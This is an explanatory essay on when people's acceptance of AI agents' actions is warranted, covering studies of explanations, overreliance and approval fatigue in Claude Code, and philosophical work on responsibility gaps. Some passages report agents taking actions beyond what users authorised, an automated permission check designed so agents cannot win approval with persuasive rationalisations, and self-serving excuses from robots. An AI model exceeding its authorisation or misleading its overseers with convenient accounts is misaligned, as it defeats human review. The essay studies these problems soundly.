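- approving an action beforehand, as the nurse would if hospital policy made the agent wait for her consent
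- following advice, as she would if the agent only recommended a hold and she carried it out
- forgiving an action afterwards, as the captain may when she learns that the robot left the crossing
- continuing to use the system, as the captain does if she sends the robot out again the next day

Any of these can happen without the others. The captain may blame the robot for leaving and still send it out tomorrow because she has no other robot. Or she may forgive it for a muddy lens but keep it in the depot until someone fits a wiper.

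Many experiments measure none of the four. They ask people how much they trust the system, which doesn't show what those people would do. In *Red or Blue Door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual-reality maze with a drone that gave them advice in each room. The researchers wanted to learn how the drone's errors and choices affected people's trust and willingness to follow its advice, but so few people followed the advice that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

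### Warranted acceptance

A person's acceptance of an action is warranted when it is based on signs that distinguish good actions from bad ones. The nurse's acceptance of a hold is warranted if she looked up the 19:40 blood result and found the drop. If she leaves the hold in place only because the notice reads well, she may still be right about this patient, but her acceptance is unwarranted because the agent writes equally well about its bad holds.

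Suppose the agent withholds 100 doses in a month. Sixty of these holds are good, 40 are bad, and the nurse reviews them all. The invented figures below compare three kinds of notice.

| Notice | Good holds accepted | Good holds refused | Bad holds accepted | Bad holds refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Fluent reasons | 48 | 12 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
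| Reasons she can check | 54 | 6 | 6 | 34 | 88 |

Fluent reasons raise the share of holds she accepts from 52 to 76 per cent, but she makes no more correct decisions, because she accepts twelve more good holds and twelve more bad ones. A hospital that tracked only acceptance would count this as a success, even though fluent notices make her ward less safe if accepting a bad hold does more damage than refusing a good one. With reasons she can check, she accepts fewer holds than with fluent ones and is right far more often.

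The table depends on what counts as a good hold. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways of grading someone who relies on an AI. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the AI turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications, a bank relies on an AI's prediction that both will repay, and one defaults. On the outcome standard, the bank was right to rely on the AI for one applicant and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard for this reason. It also suits the nurse's case, because she was not wrong to accept a hold that the evidence supported at 23:00, even if a scan later finds no bleeding.

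The strategy standard also permits people to accept an agent's action without an account. If the agent is right on 95 of every 100 holds and the nurse on 80, she does better to accept every hold than to trust her own judgement, but she then catches none of the agent's five mistakes. Fok and Weld point out that someone who relies only on past performance can never make the team better than the AI alone. To catch the mistakes, the nurse needs evidence about the particular patient, and an account is useful if it supplies that evidence.

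### Which accounts persuade people

Experiments on this question go back to the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing system. They compared three kinds of explanation: a trace of the program's reasoning steps, a justification giving the grounds for those steps, and a strategy describing the program's overall approach to the problem. Explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

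A justification in this sense supports a conclusion and need not mention any norm. Ye and Johnson expected their result to hold in other fields where decisions call for judgement, have serious consequences and cannot readily be verified, as in medicine and war. The result is uncomfortable because people who cannot verify a conclusion also cannot tell whether the justification has moved them towards the truth or away from it. The study measured how the auditors' beliefs changed, but not whether those beliefs became more accurate.

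Malle and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, tested justifications that do refer to norms. Their robots faced conflicts in which following one norm meant violating another, so some people were bound to disapprove. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who thought the robot chose wrongly. Malle and colleagues conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular violation and still consider it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. Similarly, the captain might blame her robot for the unwatched crossing and keep using it.

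The participants judged described scenarios, so none of them had a convoy waiting or had to decide whether to rely on the robot again. The finding about disagreement is also only sometimes good news. If the captain undervalues the soldier's life, a justification that restores her trust corrects her. But if the robot undervalues the convoy, the same justification makes her too willing to send the robot out.

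People also seem to want a robot to mention norms when it refuses an order. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose among a robot's possible responses to commands that it neither could nor should carry out. The choices suggest that robots should consistently mention the norm, and add the practical obstacle only in some contexts. If the captain told her robot to carry a wounded man through a river too deep for it, the robot should say "that would put him in danger," even though "the water is too deep" would be enough to explain the refusal.

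#### Excuses can work better than trade-offs

Malle's robots could justify their actions by citing a norm. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied what happens when an agent instead admits to making a trade-off at the listener's expense. Forty-four students each carried out two scouting missions in a simulation resembling a first-person shooter. A partner led the way and warned of explosives. For half the students the partner was a robot, and for the rest it was a human soldier. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm.

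In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given the student bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The students rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The averages below combine the ratings for the robot and the human, because the kind of partner made no significant difference.

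| Account and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sensor error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Sensor error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chosen risk: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chosen risk: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chosen risk: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three ratings rose after the sensor account, which is an excuse. After the other account, a thin justification, the students rated the partner slightly more able but even less benevolent than they had just after the explosion.

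Some of these reactions were unwarranted. The excuse did not make the sensor any stronger, yet the students thought better of the partner's ability. Some of them blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. But the drop in benevolence ratings was reasonable, because the students had learned that their partner would put speed before their safety, and they needed to know that before the next mission. Kox and colleagues want trust to match what a robot deserves rather than simply be as high as possible, but a manufacturer that chose its robots' accounts by these ratings would have them blame the sensor every time.

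The experiment was small, the participants were students, and a hidden researcher steered the robot. Every student heard one of the two accounts, so part of the recovery in the robot's perceived ability may just reflect the time since the bang. The passage of time cannot explain why perceived benevolence rose after one account and fell after the other. Students also liked the robot less when it had chosen the risk, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

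These results conflict less with those of Malle and colleagues than they first appear to. The partner in Kox's study stated its priority without giving a norm that justified it, and it was speaking to the person it had endangered. If the captain's robot gave the same report to her and to a driver whose truck had sat exposed on the road for three hours, the captain would probably accept it more readily.

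Other ways of repairing trust also have drawbacks. In Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?*, people felt more discomfort when a robot denied its failure than when it apologised or offered compensation, whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. An agent can easily generate a promise that is hard to keep if nobody has changed its software, so designers should probably leave promises to the people who can repair the agent.

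#### Reasons that sound wrong from a robot

An account can also fail because of who gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked people to imagine that a stranger, either a human or a small robot, offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The stranger explained that it had been eating with friends and had cookies left over. The 292 people in the final sample rated this explanation plausible for a human (5.45 on a seven-point scale) and implausible for a robot (2.75). People who found it less plausible trusted the stranger less, suspected worse intentions and were less likely to take the cookie.

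Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it. They also asked about it after people had decided whether to eat the cookie, so some participants may have called the reason implausible because they had already turned the offer down. Plausibility probably does make a difference, though, and this is a problem for honest agents because a true reason can sound absurd. If the ward agent withheld the dose because of the bed number, a notice giving that reason would alarm the nurse, as it should, while a notice about haemoglobin would reassure her. Lebrun and colleagues recommend that robots give reasons that fit what people believe robots can do. An agent can use that advice to word a true account, but should not use it to choose which reason to give.

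### Why persuasion is a poor standard

People sometimes accept a reason that explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, and 94 per cent agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the person added only "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a photocopier. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether the person gave that empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush.

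Langer's team studied favours between strangers, where nobody had to judge whether a decision was correct. Their results also suggest that people pay more attention to reasons when a request burdens them more, and withholding a blood thinner matters more than waiting for someone to copy five pages. But an agent that asks for permission dozens of times a day is making small requests, and its users may pay less attention to the reasons it gives.

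Something similar happens with advice from AI. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust in a recommendation, including one in which it did so regardless of the explanation's quality. Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) is the best-known demonstration that this can mislead people. In most earlier experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it improved their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the two were about equally good. In judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, for instance, people working alone were 87 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. They also paid bonuses that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

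Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. In a pilot study, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. It made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant change overall. The fluent notices in the table above showed much the same pattern. The main study, which had about 100 people in each condition and added book reviews and law-school admission questions, had similar results.

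For example, the AI wrongly classed one of the book reviews as positive, with 62.7 per cent confidence, and highlighted its most positive sentence. A reader in a hurry could stop there and miss the negative ending. In the pilot, highlighting the evidence for both answers led people to rely less on wrong recommendations, but they did worse overall than people who saw the evidence for only one. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an explanation that adds the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence is low. The ward agent could similarly give the clot risk more space in its notice when the signs of bleeding are weak.

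People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of interfaces that forced people to think, for example by making them wait to see an AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these interfaces, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its notices by asking nurses which they preferred might choose the ones that helped them least.

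### Accounts that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right, and often find the effort not worth it. In many earlier experiments, checking the AI's explanation took about as much work as doing the task. If an explanation made checking much easier than the task itself, people should use it and accept fewer wrong answers.

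The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested the correct one 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. They measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which take a long time to solve by eye. Writing the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, since tracing it through the maze was tedious. Overreliance also fell when people earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong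 suggestions.

Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible flaw, which made it easier for the explanations to help people catch mistakes. The ward agent's mistakes may be harder to see. It could quote the right haemoglobin figure and cite the right policy but still be wrong about the bleeding, because intravenous fluids had diluted the patient's blood. However carefully the nurse checked the notice, she would not find the error unless the notice led her to look at the fluid chart.

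Fok and Weld generalize the point about checking. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They use a demanding test, complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. Their survey lists 29 combinations of study and task. The team passed the test in all five where the explanation allowed verification. It also passed in three others, but in those cases people shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence had passed too, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. It failed in the remaining 21. This pattern supports their thesis, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known when they did.

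The format of an explanation matters less than what the reader can do with it. Suppose an AI is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a line in a trusted encyclopaedia that says Ulm, which settles the question. If the AI instead classes a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader learns only what influenced the AI, and the next paragraph may pan the film. Most explanations in the 21 failures were of the second sort. They described how the AI had decided, which was of little use to people when it had made a bad decision for a reason that sounded good.

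For the ward agent, this favours giving the nurse details she can check. A laboratory reference number lets her look up the result in seconds, and a repeat test shows whether haemoglobin is still falling. A statement that haemoglobin contributed 70 per cent to the decision gives her nothing to check. Fok and Weld also suggest a reason to include the rejected alternatives. They conjecture that showing someone the path to the recommended exit from a maze will not help them decide which of three exits is nearest, because they still have to find the other two paths, but that showing the shortest paths to all three will. Similarly, a notice that covers the signs of bleeding but not the risk of a clot leaves the nurse to assess that risk herself.

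The thesis is less helpful where an account depends on values. It works best for questions with a demonstrably correct answer, and the captain cannot look up whether life should rank above reconnaissance, as it does in her standing orders. An account can at most state that ranking plainly enough that she can tell if she disagrees with it.

Fok and Weld also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for an isolated decision. That seems right when someone is deciding whether to approve an action or follow advice, but not when they are deciding whether to keep using the system, because a hidden cause such as the robot's navigation fault may recur. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities better over time.

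### Approving agents' actions in practice

Coding agents ask people to approve their actions many times an hour. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer, and at first it asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

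Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 per cent of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them, and Anthropic thinks that most are routine. Users need to refuse the dangerous ones, and to test whether they do, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

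Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers also added little as a second line of defence, catching six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed.

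Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published these figures, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. The maze studies suggest that people check more carefully when they stand to lose something from a mistake, so users may do better on real projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

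Many users had stopped reviewing each command and, in effect, approved the agent's actions just by continuing to use it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

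Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind or matters of taste rather than errors caught, but the high rate suggests that users were reading the plans. A plan comes up less often than a command, and it describes the task in terms the user chose, whereas a single command may mean little to her. On the ward, a nurse might give more thought to one plan at the start of her shift, with the conditions for holding each patient's drugs, than to forty separate requests during the night.

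Anthropic's automated check uses what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's own messages. The designers removed these so that the agent could not win approval with a persuasive rationalisation, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. When they tried including the agent's messages and tool results, the check did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

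Even without the agent's prose, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed software change, for example, has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

People who approve actions might also do better if they saw the agent's argument later. Fok and Weld report that an explanation can anchor people's judgement if they see it before forming their own. The hospital could have each notice open with the two blood results, the time of the last dose and the policy on holds, and put the agent's reasons underneath, so that the nurse looks at the evidence first. This would take her more time and would work only if requests were rare. A nurse with two holds to review in a night can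 look up both patients' results, but one who has already approved fifty is likely to approve the next without reading it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

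## What a person must know to take responsibility for an agent's action

Suppose the nurse opens the ward agent's notice at 23:00, finds it convincing and leaves the hold in place. The patient turns out not to be bleeding, and by morning she has a clot in her lung. Her family wants to know who is responsible. The nurse had the power to override the hold, but she was in the middle of an emergency and knew only what was in the notice. Whether the nurse is responsible depends on what the family means by "responsible" and on what she could have known.

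### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table applies them to the clot.

| Sense | What it requires | Who might be responsible for the clot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome | The agent that withheld the dose, and the nurse who left the hold in place |
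| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | The nurse, if her job includes reviewing holds |
| Legal | For negligence, owing a duty of care, breaching it, and so causing a harm that the duty covers | The hospital, if it should have had someone else review holds during emergencies |
| Moral | Being a cause of the outcome, having had a real choice, and having been able to foresee the consequences | The nurse, if she could have seen that the hold was a mistake |

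Causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for either legal or moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that morally responsible people deserve blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that everyone owes to others. A nurse who weighed good evidence sensibly but was unlucky is responsible for her decision, but nobody should blame her for it.

The agent can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues deny that it can owe legal duties or be legally liable, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. They also deny that it can owe moral duties or be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. An inquiry that finds the agent caused an outcome must therefore still look for a responsible person or institution.

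### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* summarises his argument, people deserve blame for a bad outcome only if they could to some extent predict and control it, and machines that learn make both harder. If the ward agent is a neural network trained on past admissions, its programmers never wrote a rule for withholding blood thinners and may have been unable to foresee that it would withhold this dose.

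Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) retells his example of a robot that attacks enemy soldiers who are clearly surrendering. The more autonomous the robot is, the less its designers are responsible for what it does. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. That leaves the officer who sent it, but Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). War requires that somebody answer for such killings, so he concludes that armies should not use these robots.

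Champagne and Tonkens read Sparrow's argument as covering only robots that choose their own ends but cannot feel pain or pleasure, and they thought no military robot of the time qualified. Matthias's argument covers many more machines because it requires only that nobody could have predicted or controlled what the machine did. The ward agent has no ends of its own, but it can still surprise everyone who built, bought or supervised it.

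*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates gaps in blame from gaps in accountability, which arise when people cannot understand or explain what a system did. An agent that gives a good account of its actions obviously helps with gaps in accountability. In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for the less obvious claim that such an account can also help with gaps in blame.

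### The case of Herbert and April

Herbert is a human resources manager who has to fill an important management post, and April is a Black woman who applies for it. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, she can blame him. But if a fully automated system ranks the applicants and excludes her for the same reasons, no person has rejected her, and there may be nobody for her to blame. Baum and colleagues' remedy depends on five premises:

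1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person whom she can properly blame.
2. It is often unfair to blame a system's developers or buyers for one particular output, so a human in the loop should make the decision.
3. That person is responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.
4. To be in that position, she often needs an explanation of the system's output.
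5. The best explanation for this purpose gives the system's reasons.

The premises concern blame for individual decisions. Baum and colleagues exempt trivial decisions, such as which film to recommend, and leave open whether there are other ways to secure responsibility.

### Does there have to be someone to blame?

Baum and colleagues defend their first premise on grounds of incentive and justice. Herbert will probably decide more carefully if others can blame him for his decision. April also has a complaint that Berta, whose losses come from a natural disaster, does not have, because many people set up and used the system that harmed April. It seems unjust that April should be no more able than Berta to demand that someone admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

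Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. According to the summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that either responsibility for a machine's action traces back to some person, whom others can hold responsible, or it traces back to nobody, in which case the demand that somebody be responsible was never legitimate. Tigard also thinks that existing practices are adequate, since people can take measures against designers, programmers or users, or just correct the machine. *Mele’s Digital Zygote* replies that debugging a faulty network, though sensible, does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

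Tigard may well be right about what April can demand once the fully automated system has rejected her. If nobody is at fault, her anger has no proper target. But Herbert's company chose to let the system make the decision. Baum and colleagues' first premise is best understood as advice to the company, before it makes that choice, to arrange its hiring so that somebody will be responsible. Tigard's dilemma does not count against that advice.

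A more modest objection is that April only needs someone who can give reasons for the decision and express regret. Baum and colleagues agree that this would help, but think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. They grant that more could be said on both sides. They acknowledge that punishing people who are not responsible might also give them an incentive to be careful, but expect few readers to find that acceptable.

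### Why not blame the developers?

If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the blame might belong to the manufacturer, the sensor supplier or the company using the car, and then to somebody within that company. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Even when investigators can establish who did what, Baum and colleagues see two further obstacles to blaming a developer or a buyer.

Two obstacles make it hard to hold the people who made or bought a system responsible for a particular output. The first is that they may not be able to foresee it. A well-tested system can still go wrong when features of a case combine in an unusual way. Bias is especially hard to test for because developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and a system's overall statistics can look fine while it treats some people badly. The second obstacle is that the system may be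 the best anyone could have built. The least biased hiring software possible might still be unfair to a few applicants, and the people who made and bought it would have done nothing wrong. A human in the loop, by contrast, sees the particular output and decides what to do about it.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places much more blame on institutions, arguing that any accountability gap comes from their deliberate or negligent choices rather than from the technology. That is fair when a hospital buys an untested agent or leaves a single nurse to supervise it during emergencies. It does not settle the case of a hospital that tested its agent properly, staffed the ward well and was still surprised by what the agent did. That hospital is responsible for choosing to use the agent, but it is hard to see what it did wrong when the agent acted.

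Many decisions must also be made too quickly for a human to be involved. Baum and colleagues concede that a driver may have no time to take over from a self-driving car in an emergency, let alone to receive what they call an "explained handover". If such cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, they think it may be right to use them and leave the responsibility gap open. They reject this exception for lethal autonomous weapons, where they consider the stakes too high.

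The captain's robot raises the same difficulty even without a need for speed, because the hills had cut the radio link and she could not have taken part in its decision. The premise fits the ward much better. The agent had twenty minutes between the blood result and the scheduled dose, so the hospital could have required it to find somebody to approve the hold. The nurse was only on the loop, but Baum and colleagues think most of their argument can be adapted to someone in her position.

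### Knowing what one is doing

The third premise is the epistemic condition, which says that people are responsible for an action only if they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Many philosophers accept some form of it. Baum and colleagues point out that an action has many descriptions, and that someone can know that one applies without knowing that another does. In their example, which resembles Thomson's light switch case, a woman turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes her neighbour. She knows only that she is turning on the light, and is responsible only for that. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April. But if he follows a recommendation whose bias is hidden from him, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

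The nurse certainly knows the action as "leaving the hold in place". The family cares about a different description of it, "leaving a patient who is not bleeding without protection against clots".

People may also be responsible for their own ignorance. If Herbert had ignored warnings about the system, he would be indirectly to blame for what he failed to notice. Baum and colleagues therefore stipulate that a trustworthy body has accredited the system, so that he is justified in believing it unbiased. Many real users have less excuse for their ignorance than Herbert, and in some cases there is no responsibility gap because the user should have found out what they didn't know.

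*Find the Gap* objects more broadly that people routinely act with gaps in their knowledge and control, and that if such gaps abolished responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. This is a good reason not to demand too much knowledge, but the epistemic condition requires only that Herbert be in a position to recognise what matters morally about his own decision. He can meet it without understanding the software or knowing for certain that it is biased. In ordinary life, people excuse those who could not have recognised what mattered morally about their decisions.

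### When the person and the machine disagree

An explanation can put Herbert in that position. If he learns from it that the system marked April down for her race, he knows that following the recommendation would be discrimination. The clues will usually be less direct. The system may have relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, and Herbert may realise that the university is historically Black and that most of her neighbours are too. He can then check how the system ranked similar applicants. He may never be sure, but he has reason to suspect that he would be discriminating against her.

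Baum and colleagues' main argument for the fourth premise concerns disagreement between the person and the system. Herbert reviews the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three and does not explain why. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would be a good reason to prefer someone else. Herbert cannot tell which, and his own reasons are not strong enough to settle the matter. His choice to keep or reject April is therefore arbitrary, and he does not know whether he is wronging her or harming his company.

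An unexplained system therefore adds nothing when its output matches the judgment of the person in charge. If the output differs from her judgment and she is unsure, she cannot tell what she is doing, and so cannot bear the responsibility she was put there to take.

The dilemma is slightly overstated. Agreement from an independent source can make Herbert more confident, and an unexplained disagreement can prompt him to review April's file again. Baum and colleagues accept that he could also rely on whichever of the two has the better track record, but they note that the records may be equal or, as with hiring, hard to establish.

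Herbert is still responsible for something if he decides without an explanation. He knows that he is rejecting April without knowing why the system ranked her low, and that systems like this can have hidden biases. She could reasonably blame him for taking that risk with her career. But risking an applicant's prospects is a different wrong from discriminating against her, and usually a lesser one. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. An explanation is often necessary for full responsibility for the wrong that actually occurred, but not for every kind of blame.

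### Control without explanations

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a way of keeping people responsible that does not require the machine to explain itself. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, for whom people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone in the grip of a phobia may fail to respond to strong reasons, and someone who has been brainwashed responds to reasons that are not hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a larger process that includes both people and machines, and arrive at two conditions:

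- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may justly hold her responsible for them.

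The person who takes responsibility for a machine's action need not be near it when it acts. And someone in the loop may have no meaningful control, for instance if her job is to press a button whenever a light goes on.

The captain's robot could meet both conditions even if its radio were dead. It meets the tracking condition if it left the crossing because the army puts saving life first, and would have stayed if the soldier had only been resting. It meets the tracing condition if the captain knew, when she sent it out, that it might abandon the watch for a casualty and that her superior would hold her responsible if it did. She would then be responsible for the unwatched crossing even though the robot had told her nothing. This is a better account than Baum and colleagues' for machines that are out of contact or too fast to supervise.

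Tracing can fail even if everybody means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so there is a gap in responsibility.

It is also hard to establish that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. Its answers were good, but it was tracking the background rather than the animal. Testing it on a photograph of a husky in snow would have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to do so. Baum and colleagues mention the same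 sort of mistake, and an explanation that highlights the snow exposes it without anyone having to guess what to test.

Explanations are therefore one way to check whether a machine tracks human reasons, and Baum and colleagues suggest that giving them to a human in the loop may be one way to secure meaningful human control. The two accounts differ mainly over what a person needs when she is present at the decision. The nurse may know that the agent generally responds to signs of bleeding, and that the hospital's managers understand its limits. But she is the only person who could still intervene, and she cannot tell from either fact whether the agent has responded to bleeding tonight.

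### Why reasons rather than some other explanation

Baum and colleagues' last premise is that the explanation should give reasons, because people settle disagreements by comparing reasons. They mean the system's motivating reasons, which may be mistaken. Herbert and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or agree on the facts and disagree about how much they matter. The nurse can similarly doubt the haemoglobin figure, or accept it and think the agent gave too little weight to the risk of a clot.

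In their most elaborate example, April's mother paid a bribe to get her into Yale. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for her degree and also counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but is impressed by the bribe, since a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company. Suppose the system explains only that it would have recommended April if her mother had not paid. Herbert cannot tell whether the bribe cancelled the credit for her degree, counted against her, or did both, so he cannot tell where he and the system disagree.

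This is a good argument for giving reasons and their weights. The agent should still state what would have changed the decision, because the captain needs that to check the norms her robot cites.

Baum and colleagues need only a thin notion of a reason, as information that plays a certain part in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. This is their reply to the objection that an artificial neural network may have no reasons, or none that people could follow. Explanations of the system's behaviour may be simplified, as people's explanations of their own behaviour are. Where nobody can find the reasons in the system itself, Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same answers in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that.

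This suggestion could undermine their conclusion. They insist that an explanation report what actually contributed to the output, and they rule out confabulation. But a simpler model can give the same answers as the original for different reasons. If it attributes April's ranking to her frequent job changes when the original relied on her postcode, Herbert will confidently resolve the disagreement without knowing that he is discriminating. Only faithful reasons meet the epistemic condition. Designers can often supply them for agents that choose by explicit goals or separate scores, but nobody can yet do so dependably for language models.

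### Accepting responsibility in advance

Perhaps a person could become responsible for a machine's actions just by agreeing to be, whether or not she understands the machine. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or senior commander should accept, as a condition of holding office, blame and praise for whatever autonomous robots do in war. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because it would apply even if the prior agreement were her only connection to the robots' actions. They do not endorse such robots, but they argue that Sparrow overlooked this way of filling the gap in responsibility.

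They compare the commander to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do because that is part of her job. They think the arrangement is fair because the commander, unlike a scapegoat, consents to it freely and in advance. It also encourages caution, since a commander who is uneasy about accepting the blame has an excellent reason not to deploy the robots. If no commander will accept it, nobody should deploy them.

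Consent alone cannot make the commander blameworthy, because blame implies fault. If she had reason to distrust the robots she sent out, she is already to blame, whether or not she signed. If she tested them thoroughly and had good reason to use them, she has done nothing wrong, and signing does not change that. People can agree to bear the costs of someone else's mistake, but agreeing does not make them guilty of it. The law does sometimes punish without proof of fault, though Porter and colleagues note that it often does so for regulatory offences, which are very different from killing soldiers who have surrendered.

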